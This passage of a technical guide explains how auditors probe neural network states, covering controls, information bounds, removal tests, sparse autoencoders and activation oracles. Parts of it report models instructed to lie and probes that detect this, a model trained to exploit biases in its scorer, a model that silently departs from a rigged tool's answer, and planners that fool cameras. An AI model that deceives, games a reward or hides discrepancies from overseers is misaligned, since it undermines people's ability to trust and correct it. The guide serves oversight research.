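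Zhu and colleagues confirmed the loss by training a linear probe and a small nonlinear one on 50,000 states to predict each ball's position. The correlation between the predicted and true positions was above 0.99 for the white ball with both probes, but for the red ball it was 0.16 with the linear probe and 0.06 with the nonlinear one. A more elaborate probe might do better, but a planner that compares distances between states would be unlikely to benefit.

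The state had 128 numbers and the two positions need only four, so limited capacity can't explain the missing ball. The result is compatible with the proof about forward information, even though LeWorldModel's predictor uses both the state and the action, because the proof assumes a state that maximises that information. LeWorldModel's loss only requires the state to be predictable and well spread out, and 128 numbers that all describe the white ball in different ways may meet both requirements nearly as well as numbers that describe both balls. The experiments don't show why the encoder kept the white ball rather than the red one. With six white balls, it recorded the red ball's position poorly and the white balls' positions even worse.

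This evidence comes from a preprint by a company, Kaliber Labs, and the clearest failures occurred in an environment its researchers built. Joint-embedding prediction doesn't always lose objects that matter. On Push-T, a standard task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, LeWorldModel succeeded 91.2% of the time, and linear probes recovered the positions of the block and the pusher almost perfectly.

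A distance correlation near zero doesn't prove that information was lost either. In Reacher, a task with a jointed robot arm, the correlation was only 0.010, and Zhu and colleagues describe the state as collapsed. Yet their linear probe recovered the position of the arm's fingertip with a correlation of 0.998. Distances between states depend on everything the state records, so a property that contributes little to the distance can still be easy to recover.

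Scores that combine several properties can also mislead. When the researchers scored the two balls together, the linear probe had a correlation of 0.71. An auditor who saw only this score might conclude that the model's internal state encoded the rough positions of both balls, when it encoded one ball's position almost perfectly and kept almost no information about the other's.

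## Test whether the property can be read from the model at hand

Evidence from other networks can only suggest what to expect, so the auditor still has to test the model in question. Training the probe is easy, and most of the work goes into choosing labels, reading points and test cases, and making the comparisons needed to interpret the score.

### Choosing labels, reading points and test cases

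The auditor first defines Q precisely enough that two people would label the same case alike. "The writer is at risk" is too vague, while "the writer went to hospital for self-harm within 30 days of the post" is precise, if records exist. The labels must not come from the model's output. If the auditor asks the model which writers are at risk and uses its answers as labels, a probe near the last layer will predict them well even if every answer is wrong, because the model computes its answers from the state there.

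The state should be read at several layers, at all token positions, and just before and after each bottleneck. A probe that scores every token also needs a rule for combining the scores. Suppose it scores each token of a harmful passage 10 and every other token −1, and flags a text if the average is above zero. A 100-token text with 20 harmful tokens averages 1.2. A 10,000-token text with the same 20 averages −0.98, so the probe misses it. Taking the highest score instead gives 10 in both cases, but a longer text has more chances to contain a harmless token with a high score.

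In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts generalised poorly to long ones. Using the highest score of any token or short window of tokens as the prompt's score improved results on long prompts, even though the probes weren't trained on them.

The test cases must be independent of the training cases. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes to detect lies about true-or-false statements. Each statement appeared in 6 to 12 conversations, so they put all conversations about one statement on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise, a probe could have memorised a statement's label during training and reused it on the test set. For medical images, the equivalent is to split by patient.

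Cues that tend to accompany Q are harder to deal with. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can rely on such a cue even when it doesn't need to. Suppose the state has two numbers, where the sign of the first always gives Q and the second records something else, such as the topic. The "yes" cases in the training data are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the "no" cases are (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first number alone classifies all four correctly. But a probe trained for the widest margin between the groups gives both numbers equal weight, because this widens the margin from 1 to 1.41. It misclassifies a new "yes" case at (1, −3). Ordinary log-loss training also tends towards the widest margin if it runs long enough.

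The auditor therefore needs test cases in which the likely cues don't match Q. If a hospital uses one brand of scanner mainly in its emergency department, a probe for the brand may be detecting how ill the patients are instead, so the test set should contain equally ill patients for each brand. Kramár and colleagues included harmless security questions that resemble attacks and drew every test set from a different source than the training and validation data.

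The auditor should also choose the layer and the probe on a validation set, and use the test set only once. Suppose no layer carries information about a balanced yes-or-no property, and the auditor tries 32 layers on the same 400 cases. If the layers' scores were independent, the chance that at least one reached 55% accuracy would be more than half. Neighbouring layers have similar scores, so the real chance is lower, but still much higher than for a single layer.

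### From linear to flexible probes

Auditors usually start with a linear probe and then try more flexible ones. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, derive an order for trying them. They prove that if two networks give the same outputs through a linear last layer, then, under standard assumptions, a linear transformation and a constant shift turn one network's final state into the other's. A family of probes should therefore give the same result on both. A family limited to a few of the state's numbers does not meet this requirement, because one network may store in a single number what the other spreads over hundreds. Among families with a limited number of freely adjustable coefficients, only polynomials up to a given degree meet it.

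A linear probe is a polynomial of degree 1. A probe of degree 2 can also multiply pairs of numbers, which is enough to solve the matching-coins puzzle. If heads is 1 and tails is −1, the product is 1 when the coins match and −1 when they don't. But a full probe of degree 2 is much larger. For a state of 4,096 numbers, it has about 8.4 million coefficients, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe. Lee and Kondor instead use a product of two linear readings plus a third linear reading, which takes about 12,000 coefficients. On a task that depends on agreement between tokens, their probe's AUROC was 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points higher than a linear probe's.

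The theorem covers only the final layer, and the right degree depends on the property, so auditors should report the score for each family they try. Success with a linear probe suggests that the network represents Q in a simple form. A very flexible probe's success is weaker evidence of this, because the probe itself may do much of the computation needed to recover Q.

### Comparisons that give a score meaning

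A score of 80% means little on its own. Four comparisons help to interpret it.

| Comparison | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|
| A model trained on the raw input | Whether the input reveals Q at all, and how easily |
| The same probe on an untrained copy of the network | Whether training made Q more readable |
| The same probe trained on control labels | How well the probe could do by memorising |
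| The same probe on a copy trained to carry Q | Whether the procedure would have found Q |

**Raw input.** If a strong model trained on the raw input can't predict Q either, the labels may be unreliable or the input may not determine Q, and the failed probe is weak evidence about the network. If a very simple model succeeds, the input may contain an obvious cue to Q. In Goyal and colleagues' study, probes that received only the text of the question and reply detected lies with an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the language model. An auditor who saw only the score from the internal state would overestimate how much the state contributed.

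An **untrained network** scrambles its input with random weights, but often leaves much of it readable. Badger's decoder recovered almost as much text from a language model with random weights as from a trained one, so its score on the trained model was not evidence that the model had learned anything. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) cites Zhang and Bowman's earlier finding that limiting the number of labelled examples helps to distinguish trained networks from random ones.

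Hewitt and Liang asked how much of a probe's score could come from memorising. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for each word's part of speech, using 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it for every occurrence. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They call the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task selectivity.

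A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its extra 0.1 points on the real tags may come from memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units left accuracy on the real tags at 97.2% and raised selectivity to 16.6 points. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second layer's selectivity was 5.4 points higher.

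Later papers question whether selectivity is the right measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, so the best model for the control task just memorises each word's tag. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new type of probe scored 74.5% on random tags, 19.8 points below its score on real ones. It was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this contradiction to the assumption that a state can't carry information about random labels. That assumption is wrong when a state identifies the word, because the state then also determines any label that depends only on the word.

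*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures effort instead of accuracy, by counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the states, including the bits needed to describe the probe. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, quotes a case in which the accuracies on real and random labels were close, at 97.5% and 91.9%, but sending the real labels took 85 kilobits and the random ones 470.

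The control should generally give the probe only the cue that the auditor suspects it of using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will help it reach the right answer when inserted into another run. Early states helped more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only useful cue. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had detected more than position.

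If a probe fails to read Q, the auditor runs a positive control to check that the procedure would have found Q if it had been there. The auditor adds a layer to a copy of the network and trains the copy further, with an extra loss that rewards predicting Q from the state at the reading point. The auditor then removes the added layer and repeats the original procedure on the copy, with the same probe family and the same number of labelled cases. If the probe fails again, its failure on the original model is uninformative.

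A probe that succeeds on the copy can find Q when training has made Q prominent, but the original may encode Q much more weakly. The auditor can estimate the weakest signal the probe can detect by adding a signal of known strength to the original states. Suppose the states are normally distributed along some direction with a standard deviation of 1, and the auditor adds 0.5 along it for "yes" cases and subtracts 0.5 for "no" cases. The best possible classifier using only that direction is then right 69% of the time. If the probe reaches only 52%, it can't find signals of this strength with the data it has.

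### How many bits a score implies

An accuracy on test cases gives a lower limit on the mutual information between Q and the state. Let Q be a balanced yes-or-no property, let Q̂ be the probe's guess, and let e be the share of wrong guesses. The probe computes Q̂ from the state alone, so by the data processing inequality

I(Q;Z) ≥ I(Q;Q̂) = 1 − H(Q|Q̂).

Someone who knows the guess can work out Q from whether the guess was wrong, and the reverse. The uncertainty about Q given the guess therefore equals the uncertainty about whether the guess was wrong. That is at most h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e), the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability e. This is Fano's inequality for two values, and it gives

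I(Q;Z) ≥ 1 − h(e).

The table applies it to 400 independent test cases. The last column uses the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, which is the more cautious choice.

| Accuracy | 95% interval | Bits implied by the accuracy | Bits implied by the lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% to 60% | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| 70% | 66% to 74% | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 90% | 87% to 93% | 0.53 | 0.44 |

An accuracy of 55% on 400 cases is barely distinguishable from guessing. On 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from 45% to 65%. If the 400 cases come from only 40 patients, the interval is probably wider than the one in the table, because cases from the same patient resemble each other.

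When Q has K possible values, the lower limit is H(Q) − h(e) − e log₂(K − 1). In the SimCLR rotation test, the reader's accuracy of 67.6% before the projection head implies at least 0.58 of the 2 possible bits, and its accuracy of 25.6% after the head implies at least about 0.0001. H(Q) is small for a rare property. If 1% of writers are at risk, H(Q) is 0.08 bits, and a probe that always answers "no" is 99% accurate but gives a lower limit of zero.

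A probe's poor score doesn't limit how much information the state may carry about the property. From the linear probe's score for matching coins, we can conclude only that the state carries at least zero bits, though it carries 1 bit. If the best possible reader has error rate e, the state carries at most 1 − 2e bits about a balanced property, or 0.1 bits if that reader is 55% accurate. But the auditor knows only the probe's error rate, which may be far higher than the best possible reader's.

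### Finding the cause of a failed reading

To find out why a probe did badly, the auditor can start from its average log loss L on fresh cases. With 𝒱 for the family of probes, as in the definition of usable information, the excess over the best possible prediction from the full input splits into three parts:

L − H(Q|X) = [H(Q|Z) − H(Q|X)] + [H_𝒱(Q|Z) − H(Q|Z)] + [L − H_𝒱(Q|Z)].

The first bracket is the information gap, which no reader of the state can close. The second is the accessibility gap, which a more flexible probe can reduce. The third is the fitting gap, which more data or better training can reduce.

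Li and Shen calculated all three for their controller. Their loss measures the quality of the response instead of prediction error, but the split works the same way. With 16 on/off features from layer 19 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average loss was 0.466, compared with 0.338 for the best controller with full information. Of the difference, 0.060 came from missing information, 0.047 from the restricted rule and 0.022 from fitting. These don't add up exactly because of rounding.

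The researchers then changed the causes one at a time. A controller that always makes the same choice had an accessibility gap of 0.143. A linear rule lowered it to 0.047, allowing pairs of features to interact lowered it to 0.007, and allowing triples removed it. In a separate experiment, raising the number of training cases from 16 to 144 lowered the fitting gap from 0.130 to zero. Those 144 cases were the whole population they sampled from, so the result doesn't show that 144 cases are enough to handle unfamiliar ones. Neither change affects the information gap, which the auditor can close only by reading something else.

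Li and Shen could calculate the information gap because on/off features produce a limited number of distinct states. With continuous activations, nearly every case has its own state, and a flexible enough rule can memorise them all. The auditor then has to estimate the gaps by varying the probe and the data. Suppose Q is balanced, so that guessing gives a loss of 1 bit, and the auditor measures the following:

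| Reader | Labelled cases | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 500 | 0.9 bits |
| Linear probe | 5,000 | 0.8 bits |
| Probe of degree 2 | 5,000 | 0.5 bits |
| Large model trained on the raw input | 5,000 | 0.2 bits |

More data recovered 0.1 bits and a richer probe another 0.3, so the first probe failed at least partly because the auditor used too little data and too simple a probe. The remaining 0.3-bit difference between what was read from the state and from the raw input may be information the state lacks, or a better probe might still recover it. The state carries at least 0.5 bits about Q, and the information gap could be anywhere from zero to 0.5 bits.

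### What access, data and computing power contribute

Outside auditors often have to negotiate for access, so they need to know which resource would help most. Goyal and colleagues varied three resources for three audit tasks: how many of a model's layers the auditor can read, how many queries or examples the auditor has, and how large the auditor's probe is.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and a probe that estimated each gap from the classifier's responses. Reading the classifier's internal layers reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Enlarging the probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and for larger probes, increasing the queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the classifier's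 outputs. If the predictions are yes or no and about evenly split, a direct estimate has a standard error of about 0.5 with 4 queries and about 0.1 with 100.

The second task was to detect whether a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. When the auditor saw only the yes-or-no prediction, the AUROC stayed at 0.50 regardless of data or computing power. Access to the classifier's raw score raised it by 0.08 on average. The layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the layer nearest the input kept details that later layers had lost.

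The lie detection experiment used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, each instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe first received only the question and the reply. The next step added a summary of the probabilities the model had given to the words of its reply, and later steps added the hidden layers one by one, starting near the output.

| What the auditor has | AUROC |
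|---|---|
| 3,000 conversations, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 conversations, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 conversations, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

The first hidden layer added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of conversations from 100 to 3,000 added 0.17 without hidden layers but only 0.06 with them. With 3,000 conversations, a probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035. These figures are averages, and results differed between models. On Mistral, full access added 0.21, deeper layers kept helping, and enough data could replace the hidden layers. On Gemma, full access added only 0.08.

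The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on. With all layers and all the data, their average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind they were trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. When a model lied by giving a different answer than it gives under neutral conditions, the probes did no better than chance on Llama and Mistral, with AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.47. On average, more training data made the results on new kinds slightly worse.

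The likely explanation is that the training data labeled a reply as a lie only if the model had received an instruction to deceive. The probe didn't receive the instruction, but the model did, so the activations for the reply could carry traces of it. A probe could then score 0.99 by detecting the instruction instead of the lie. Splitting the data by statement doesn't prevent this, because the instruction appears with the lies in both the training and test sets. To separate the two, the auditor would need replies in which the model received the instruction but answered truthfully, or lied without it.

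The figures depend on how Goyal and colleagues read the activations. They averaged the activations over all tokens of the reply and compressed them to 256 numbers per layer, and their largest lie-detection probe had 30,000 parameters. A better method might gain more from the deeper layers. They also report some comparisons as the best of 64 runs on the test set, so those scores are somewhat higher than an auditor with one run should expect.

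### Removing the property to see whether the network uses it

A probe can't show whether the network uses Q. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test this by removing Q from the state and letting the network continue. If the network's performance drops, it probably relied on Q. They remove Q as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict Q from the states.
2. Delete from every state the directions the probe uses.
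3. Train a new probe on the result, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

Because any deletion can reduce performance, they also delete the same number of random directions. If this reduces performance as much, the test gives no evidence that the network uses Q. In a second control, they give the network the correct values of Q and retrain its last layer. If performance recovers, the drop was due to the loss of Q.

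"Amnesic Probing" tested six linguistic properties in BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. In the main test, BERT could see the word it had to predict and was correct 94% of the time. Removing information about coarse part-of-speech tags from its internal state lowered accuracy to 61.9%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Removing information about where phrases begin left accuracy at 94.2%, even though a probe could read this information with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for guessing. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal, though six are too few for a firm conclusion.

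Phrase boundaries can be read from BERT's internal state but are apparently unused. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used them in earlier layers, so the finding applies only from the layer where they were read onwards. The finding is also less clear when BERT has to predict hidden words, as it was trained to do. In that case, removing information about where phrases begin and end lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions.

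The result can depend on the method of removal. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests with Elazar and colleagues' method, INLP, and two alternatives. For each label, mean projection deletes the direction from the average state of all other cases to the average state of the cases with that label. LEACE removes everything a linear probe could use while changing the states as little as possible. The table shows how often BERT still predicted the right word, first after targeted removal and then after removing the same number of random directions.

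| Property removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With INLP, random removal did more harm than targeted removal in two of the three cases, so those two tests can't be used to infer what BERT uses. INLP made 779 and 765 deletions there, and BERT's state has only 768 numbers, so hardly anything was left. The other two methods made at most 45 deletions, and with them targeted removal always did more harm than random removal. Giving back the correct labels also restored accuracy to about 97%.

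Kumar and colleagues identify a deeper weakness, which is that if the probe relies partly on a cue, removal deletes the cue as well. In the example with four states, deleting the direction used by the widest-margin probe turns (1, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0), and turns (3, −1) into (2, −2). A network that used only the second number, the topic, could no longer classify half the cases, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the network had used Q. The deletion also leaves Q readable from the other half.

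Mean projection handles this example correctly. The average "yes" state is (2, 0) and the average "no" state is (−2, 0), so the projection deletes only the first number. But if (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are three times as common as the other two states, the averages become (1.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −0.5), and mean projection damages the second number too. No method avoids such damage entirely when Q and the task overlap. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) made one feature depend increasingly on the property to be erased. The erasure kept working, and features unrelated to the property stayed almost intact, but the overlapping feature degraded as the dependence grew.

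*MANCE* (2026) has two useful checks for any removal test. The auditor trains a new nonlinear probe on the edited states to see whether Q is gone, and measures how well a probe can still read an unrelated property. *LIBERTy* (2026) adds that some properties have no natural "absent" value. A patient can lack a symptom, but removing an occupation from a text's state doesn't correspond to any real text. For such properties, the auditor can instead change the state from one value to another, such as from one occupation to another, and see whether the output changes.

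If removing Q has no effect, the network may still be using a copy of Q that the removal missed. In a transformer, later layers can get Q from other tokens, and a linear removal method may leave Q encoded nonlinearly. The auditor should repeat the test on all tokens before reporting that the network doesn't use Q.

### Readable does not mean usable for every purpose

A successful probe also doesn't show that the state is useful for other purposes, such as finding similar cases. If Q barely affects the distance between states, as with the fingertip's position in Reacher, a probe can read Q well even though the nearest state in a collection often has a different value of Q.

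Truong found a gap of this kind in a study of training. He trained small transformers on an arithmetic task and saved copies along the way. He then continued training from each copy, briefly tripling the weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, to see how this would change the loss on test data 500 steps later. The response was reproducible, with 93% of the variance coming from differences between copies and only 7% from chance in the continued training.

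Truong then described each copy by 15 measurements of its weights, activations and gradients. Within a training run, these measurements helped predict how a copy would respond, even after he accounted for its loss and the size of its weights. They explained up to 17.5% of the remaining variation in runs not used for fitting.

He next used the same measurements to match each copy with one from a different run that would respond similarly. Using them alongside the loss and weight size, rather than those two alone, made the matches 16.1% closer. But when he shuffled the measurements between runs, the median improvement was still 12.9%, and 30% of the shuffled versions did at least as well as the unshuffled one. So there was no good evidence that the measurements could match copies across runs, although they could locate a copy within its own run.

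Truong also added an artificial signal to the measurements as a positive control. The test detected it reliably once it was about 7.7 times as strong as the corresponding signal in the real data, so the test would have found a strong signal but could have missed a weak one. The study covers one small architecture and one task, and its 15 measurements describe a whole network, not the network's state for a single input.

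An auditor should therefore test the state the way someone intends to use it. If a hospital wants to find past scans from the same brand of scanner by comparing states, it should measure how often the scans with the nearest states come from that brand. If a developer plans to fine-tune the model, the inductive bias probe is closer to the intended use than a probe on frozen activations.

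## Decide what a reading supports and what to do when it fails

These tests give an auditor up to four kinds of result: how well a model trained on the raw input predicts Q, the probe results from early layers, the probe results from the reading point, and the effect of removing Q. The table gives the strongest claim that each combination supports.

| Raw input | Early layers | Reading point | Removal test | Strongest claim |
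|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not readable | Not readable | Not readable | Nothing to remove | None, because the labels may be poor or the input may not determine Q |
| Readable | Readable | Not readable, and the positive control failed too | Not run | None about the reading point, because the test was too weak |
| Readable | Readable | Not readable, though the positive control worked | Removing Q from the early layers changes nothing | Readers of this kind, with this much data, can't recover Q here |
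| Readable | Readable | Not readable, though the positive control worked | Removing Q from the early layers changes the output | The network probably used Q earlier, and these readers can't recover it here |
| Readable | Readable | Readable, but no better than in an untrained copy | Not run | The state carries Q, perhaps only because the input does |
| Readable | Hard to read | Readable, and better than in an untrained copy | Not run | Training made Q easier to read |
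| Readable | Readable | Readable | The output changes more than after random removal | The state carries Q, and the output probably depends on it |
| Readable | Readable | Readable | The output stays the same, and a new nonlinear probe can't find Q at any token | The state carries Q, and the output doesn't seem to depend on it for the inputs tested |

A property can affect the output even if nobody can recover it at the reading point. For example, the choices of the three-area network described earlier depended on colour, though a probe could barely recover colour from the network's last area.

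None of these combinations shows that the state is free of Q, because they all depend on which readers the auditor tried.

### What independence from an attribute would guarantee

Suppose an auditor could prove that the state Z is independent of Q, so that I(Q;Z) = 0. By the data processing inequality, any output computed from Z alone would also carry no information about Q. If Q is a patient's group, the network would flag the same share of patients in every group. This is no longer guaranteed if a later step also uses data that contains information about the group, such as the patient's record.

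Independence doesn't make error rates equal. Let p be the share of a group that is ill, t the share of ill patients the network flags, and f the share of healthy patients it flags. The network then flags a share pt + (1 − p)f of the group. If t and f are the same in two groups, the shares flagged differ by

(p₁ − p₂)(t − f).

Independence requires this difference to be zero. If illness is more common in one group, the difference is zero only when t equals f, so the network flags ill and healthy patients equally often and is useless. Suppose 20% of one group and 10% of the other are ill, and the network flags 15% of each. It must miss at least a quarter of the ill patients in the first group. In the second group it can flag every ill patient, but then it must also flag about 6% of the healthy ones.

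Error rates can differ between groups even when illness is equally common in both. Suppose half the scans in each group show a certain sign. In the first group, everyone with the sign is ill and everyone else is healthy, while in the second group the reverse is true. A state that records only the sign is independent of the group, but a network that flags everyone with the sign is always right in the first group and always wrong in the second.

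A network can treat two groups differently even when its state is nearly independent of group membership. For example, if the groups are equal in size and the state carries only 0.01 bits about the group, the network can still flag 44% of one group and 56% of the other. A failed linear probe can't rule out that much information or even much more, because a linear probe can miss a full bit, as in the matching coins example, and a later layer can still base the whole output on it.

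A claim of independence therefore needs an argument based on how the developer built the state, for example by adding enough noise. Without one, the auditor can only report the failed readings and the weakest signal that the positive control could detect. If the concern is that errors differ between groups, the auditor should measure each group's errors directly. With 400 ill patients per group and a network that finds about 80% of them, the estimated difference in detection rate between two groups has a standard error of just under 3 percentage points.

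### Knowledge that may not be there

An auditor who hopes to find knowledge of Q has a different problem, which is how to make the model report what it has worked out. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) imagines a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning algorithm uses the model to search for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that the picture looks fine whatever really happens. The model may have worked out that this will happen, but the sensor readings it predicts don't reveal it.

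The obvious way to train a reader, using cases where people know the answer, can produce one that predicts people's conclusions instead of reporting the truth. Suppose cameras film a diamond in a vault, and people label 1,000 cases by whether the diamond is still there, but faked pictures lead them to label 10 wrongly. A reader that reports the diamond's true fate mismatches those 10 labels, while one that predicts what people would conclude from the picture matches all 1,000. Training therefore favours the second reader, which Christiano and colleagues call a human simulator, even though those 10 cases are the ones that matter. Removing the 10 bad labels doesn't solve the problem, because both readers then fit the data equally well.

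All this assumes that the model's state contains the answer. Gerlach gives a reason to think it does in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an announcement of a talk by Christiano. Training favours whatever knowledge improves a system's predictions. A model that has to predict the next frame of a video, for instance, does better if it works out where each object is and how fast it is moving.

This is plausible for only some facts. Suppose a thief sticks a photograph of the diamond over the lens. To predict the next frames, the model has to represent that the camera will show a still picture, but not whether the thief then takes the diamond, because the frames are the same either way. The model could record the tampering and carry no information about the diamond. If the photograph sometimes falls off in the training videos, later frames do depend on the diamond, and a model that predicts them well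 has to represent whether the diamond is still there. A network can also drop a visible object that its task requires, as the world model that lost one of two balls did.

If the state lacks the answer, a better reader won't help. A separate model may still infer the answer if the input determines it, for instance because the planned actions include the theft. Otherwise someone has to add a new measurement, such as a scale under the diamond. Until then, a good picture predicted by the original model is not evidence that the diamond is safe.

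### Sparse autoencoders as readers

The auditor's tools can lose information too. A sparse autoencoder approximates a state as a weighted sum of a few directions, or features, chosen from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something recognisable. But the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the state, and including a property that hardly changes the state barely reduces the training error. If a yes-or-no property accounts for 0.1% of the variance of the states, an autoencoder can leave it out and still explain 99.9%, even if a linear probe could read that property perfectly from the original state.

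*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested this on synthetic states built from known features. Three of four leading autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. On real activations, the researchers compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns they had constrained to random values. The constrained versions scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 when a probe could use only a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 when the researchers edited features to change the output.

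A sparse autoencoder can also miss features because its dictionary is too small. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses autoencoders with 4,096 dictionary entries on synthetic data with 16,384 known features. Even if every entry matched a different true feature, the autoencoder would miss three quarters of them. The study also includes autoencoders with random weights and a perfect one built from the true features, so readers can check whether a benchmark separates good autoencoders from bad ones.

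One defence of autoencoders is that the benchmark may be flawed when a random version scores well on it. Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion is compatible with this defence, since they say only that current measures aren't enough to certify that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

Autoencoders have also helped confirm findings from other methods. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) examines a case in which Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 used a rigged tool to solve an arithmetic problem. The tool returned 492, but the model gave the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. Autoencoder features indicated that the model had computed an answer ending in 91 before it called the tool, and that it relied on that answer more than on the tool's.

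The same researchers found autoencoders much less useful in a full audit. They audited a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, such as higher scores for recipes that include chocolate. An autoencoder trained on general text revealed features for individual biases, including the one for chocolate, but not for the idea that connected them. In an earlier study, auditing agents had succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the documents that taught the model about these biases, and failed with one trained without them. An auditor shouldn't expect an autoencoder to have a separate feature for a property that is rare or missing in its training text.

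### Models that describe activations in words

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more flexible reader called an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "Is the model hiding something?" According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *activation oracles*, these oracles generalise far beyond their training data. In one test, a model played the game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it, and an oracle could recover the word from the model's activations.

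Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) had less success in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. They tried the published oracles on new safety tasks, and a language model judge rated 49% of the answers vague or generic. Many correct answers proved little, because much of an oracle's training consists of recovering words near the activation. If the nearby text mentions modular arithmetic, an oracle can correctly give modular arithmetic as the model's current topic by recovering those words alone.

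To control for this, the researchers collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that a model had written both when its problem was complete and when the problem lacked a necessary fact. The model's internal states differed between the two situations even though the words were the same. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified what was missing. It did better when the researchers pushed a model's activations slightly towards talking like a pirate, and detected the change while the text still looked normal to another language model.

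In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) reply that part of the failure comes from how people use and score oracles. Oracles based on Qwen models tend to answer "No" to everything. On one test for flattery of the user, an oracle's accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing, but its AUROC was 0.83 because it tended to give "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct. This bias toward "No" can't explain the whole failure, since Jakkli and colleagues already reported AUROCs for some tests, including 0.60 for detecting answers swayed by the user. But it could partly explain the 53 identical verdicts, which may hide small shifts in probability.

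Bauer and colleagues also trained better oracles, using questions about the model's own reasoning that are hard to answer from nearby text. Together with other changes, this raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They acknowledge that the new oracles still often invent details. Asking the same question repeatedly and checking whether the answers agree helps. On the Taboo task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers accepted only answers that at least 8 of 10 attempts agreed on, 94.3% of accepted answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases produced an accepted answer.

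An oracle can also learn to overlook the very thing an auditor wants to find. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo, each with its own secret word. One might expect an oracle trained on a particular copy to become a specialist in it, but the researchers found the opposite. These are the results for copies trained only on the game and willing to give hints:

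| Oracle trained on | Secret word recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% |

Probes could still find the word inside the oracle, so the information had reached the oracle but not its answer, possibly because the word was present throughout training, so it never helped the oracle choose between answers. *Activation oracles significantly underperform without a safe…* describes a similar problem, in which an oracle trained from a model that already had an unwanted habit rarely identified the habit.

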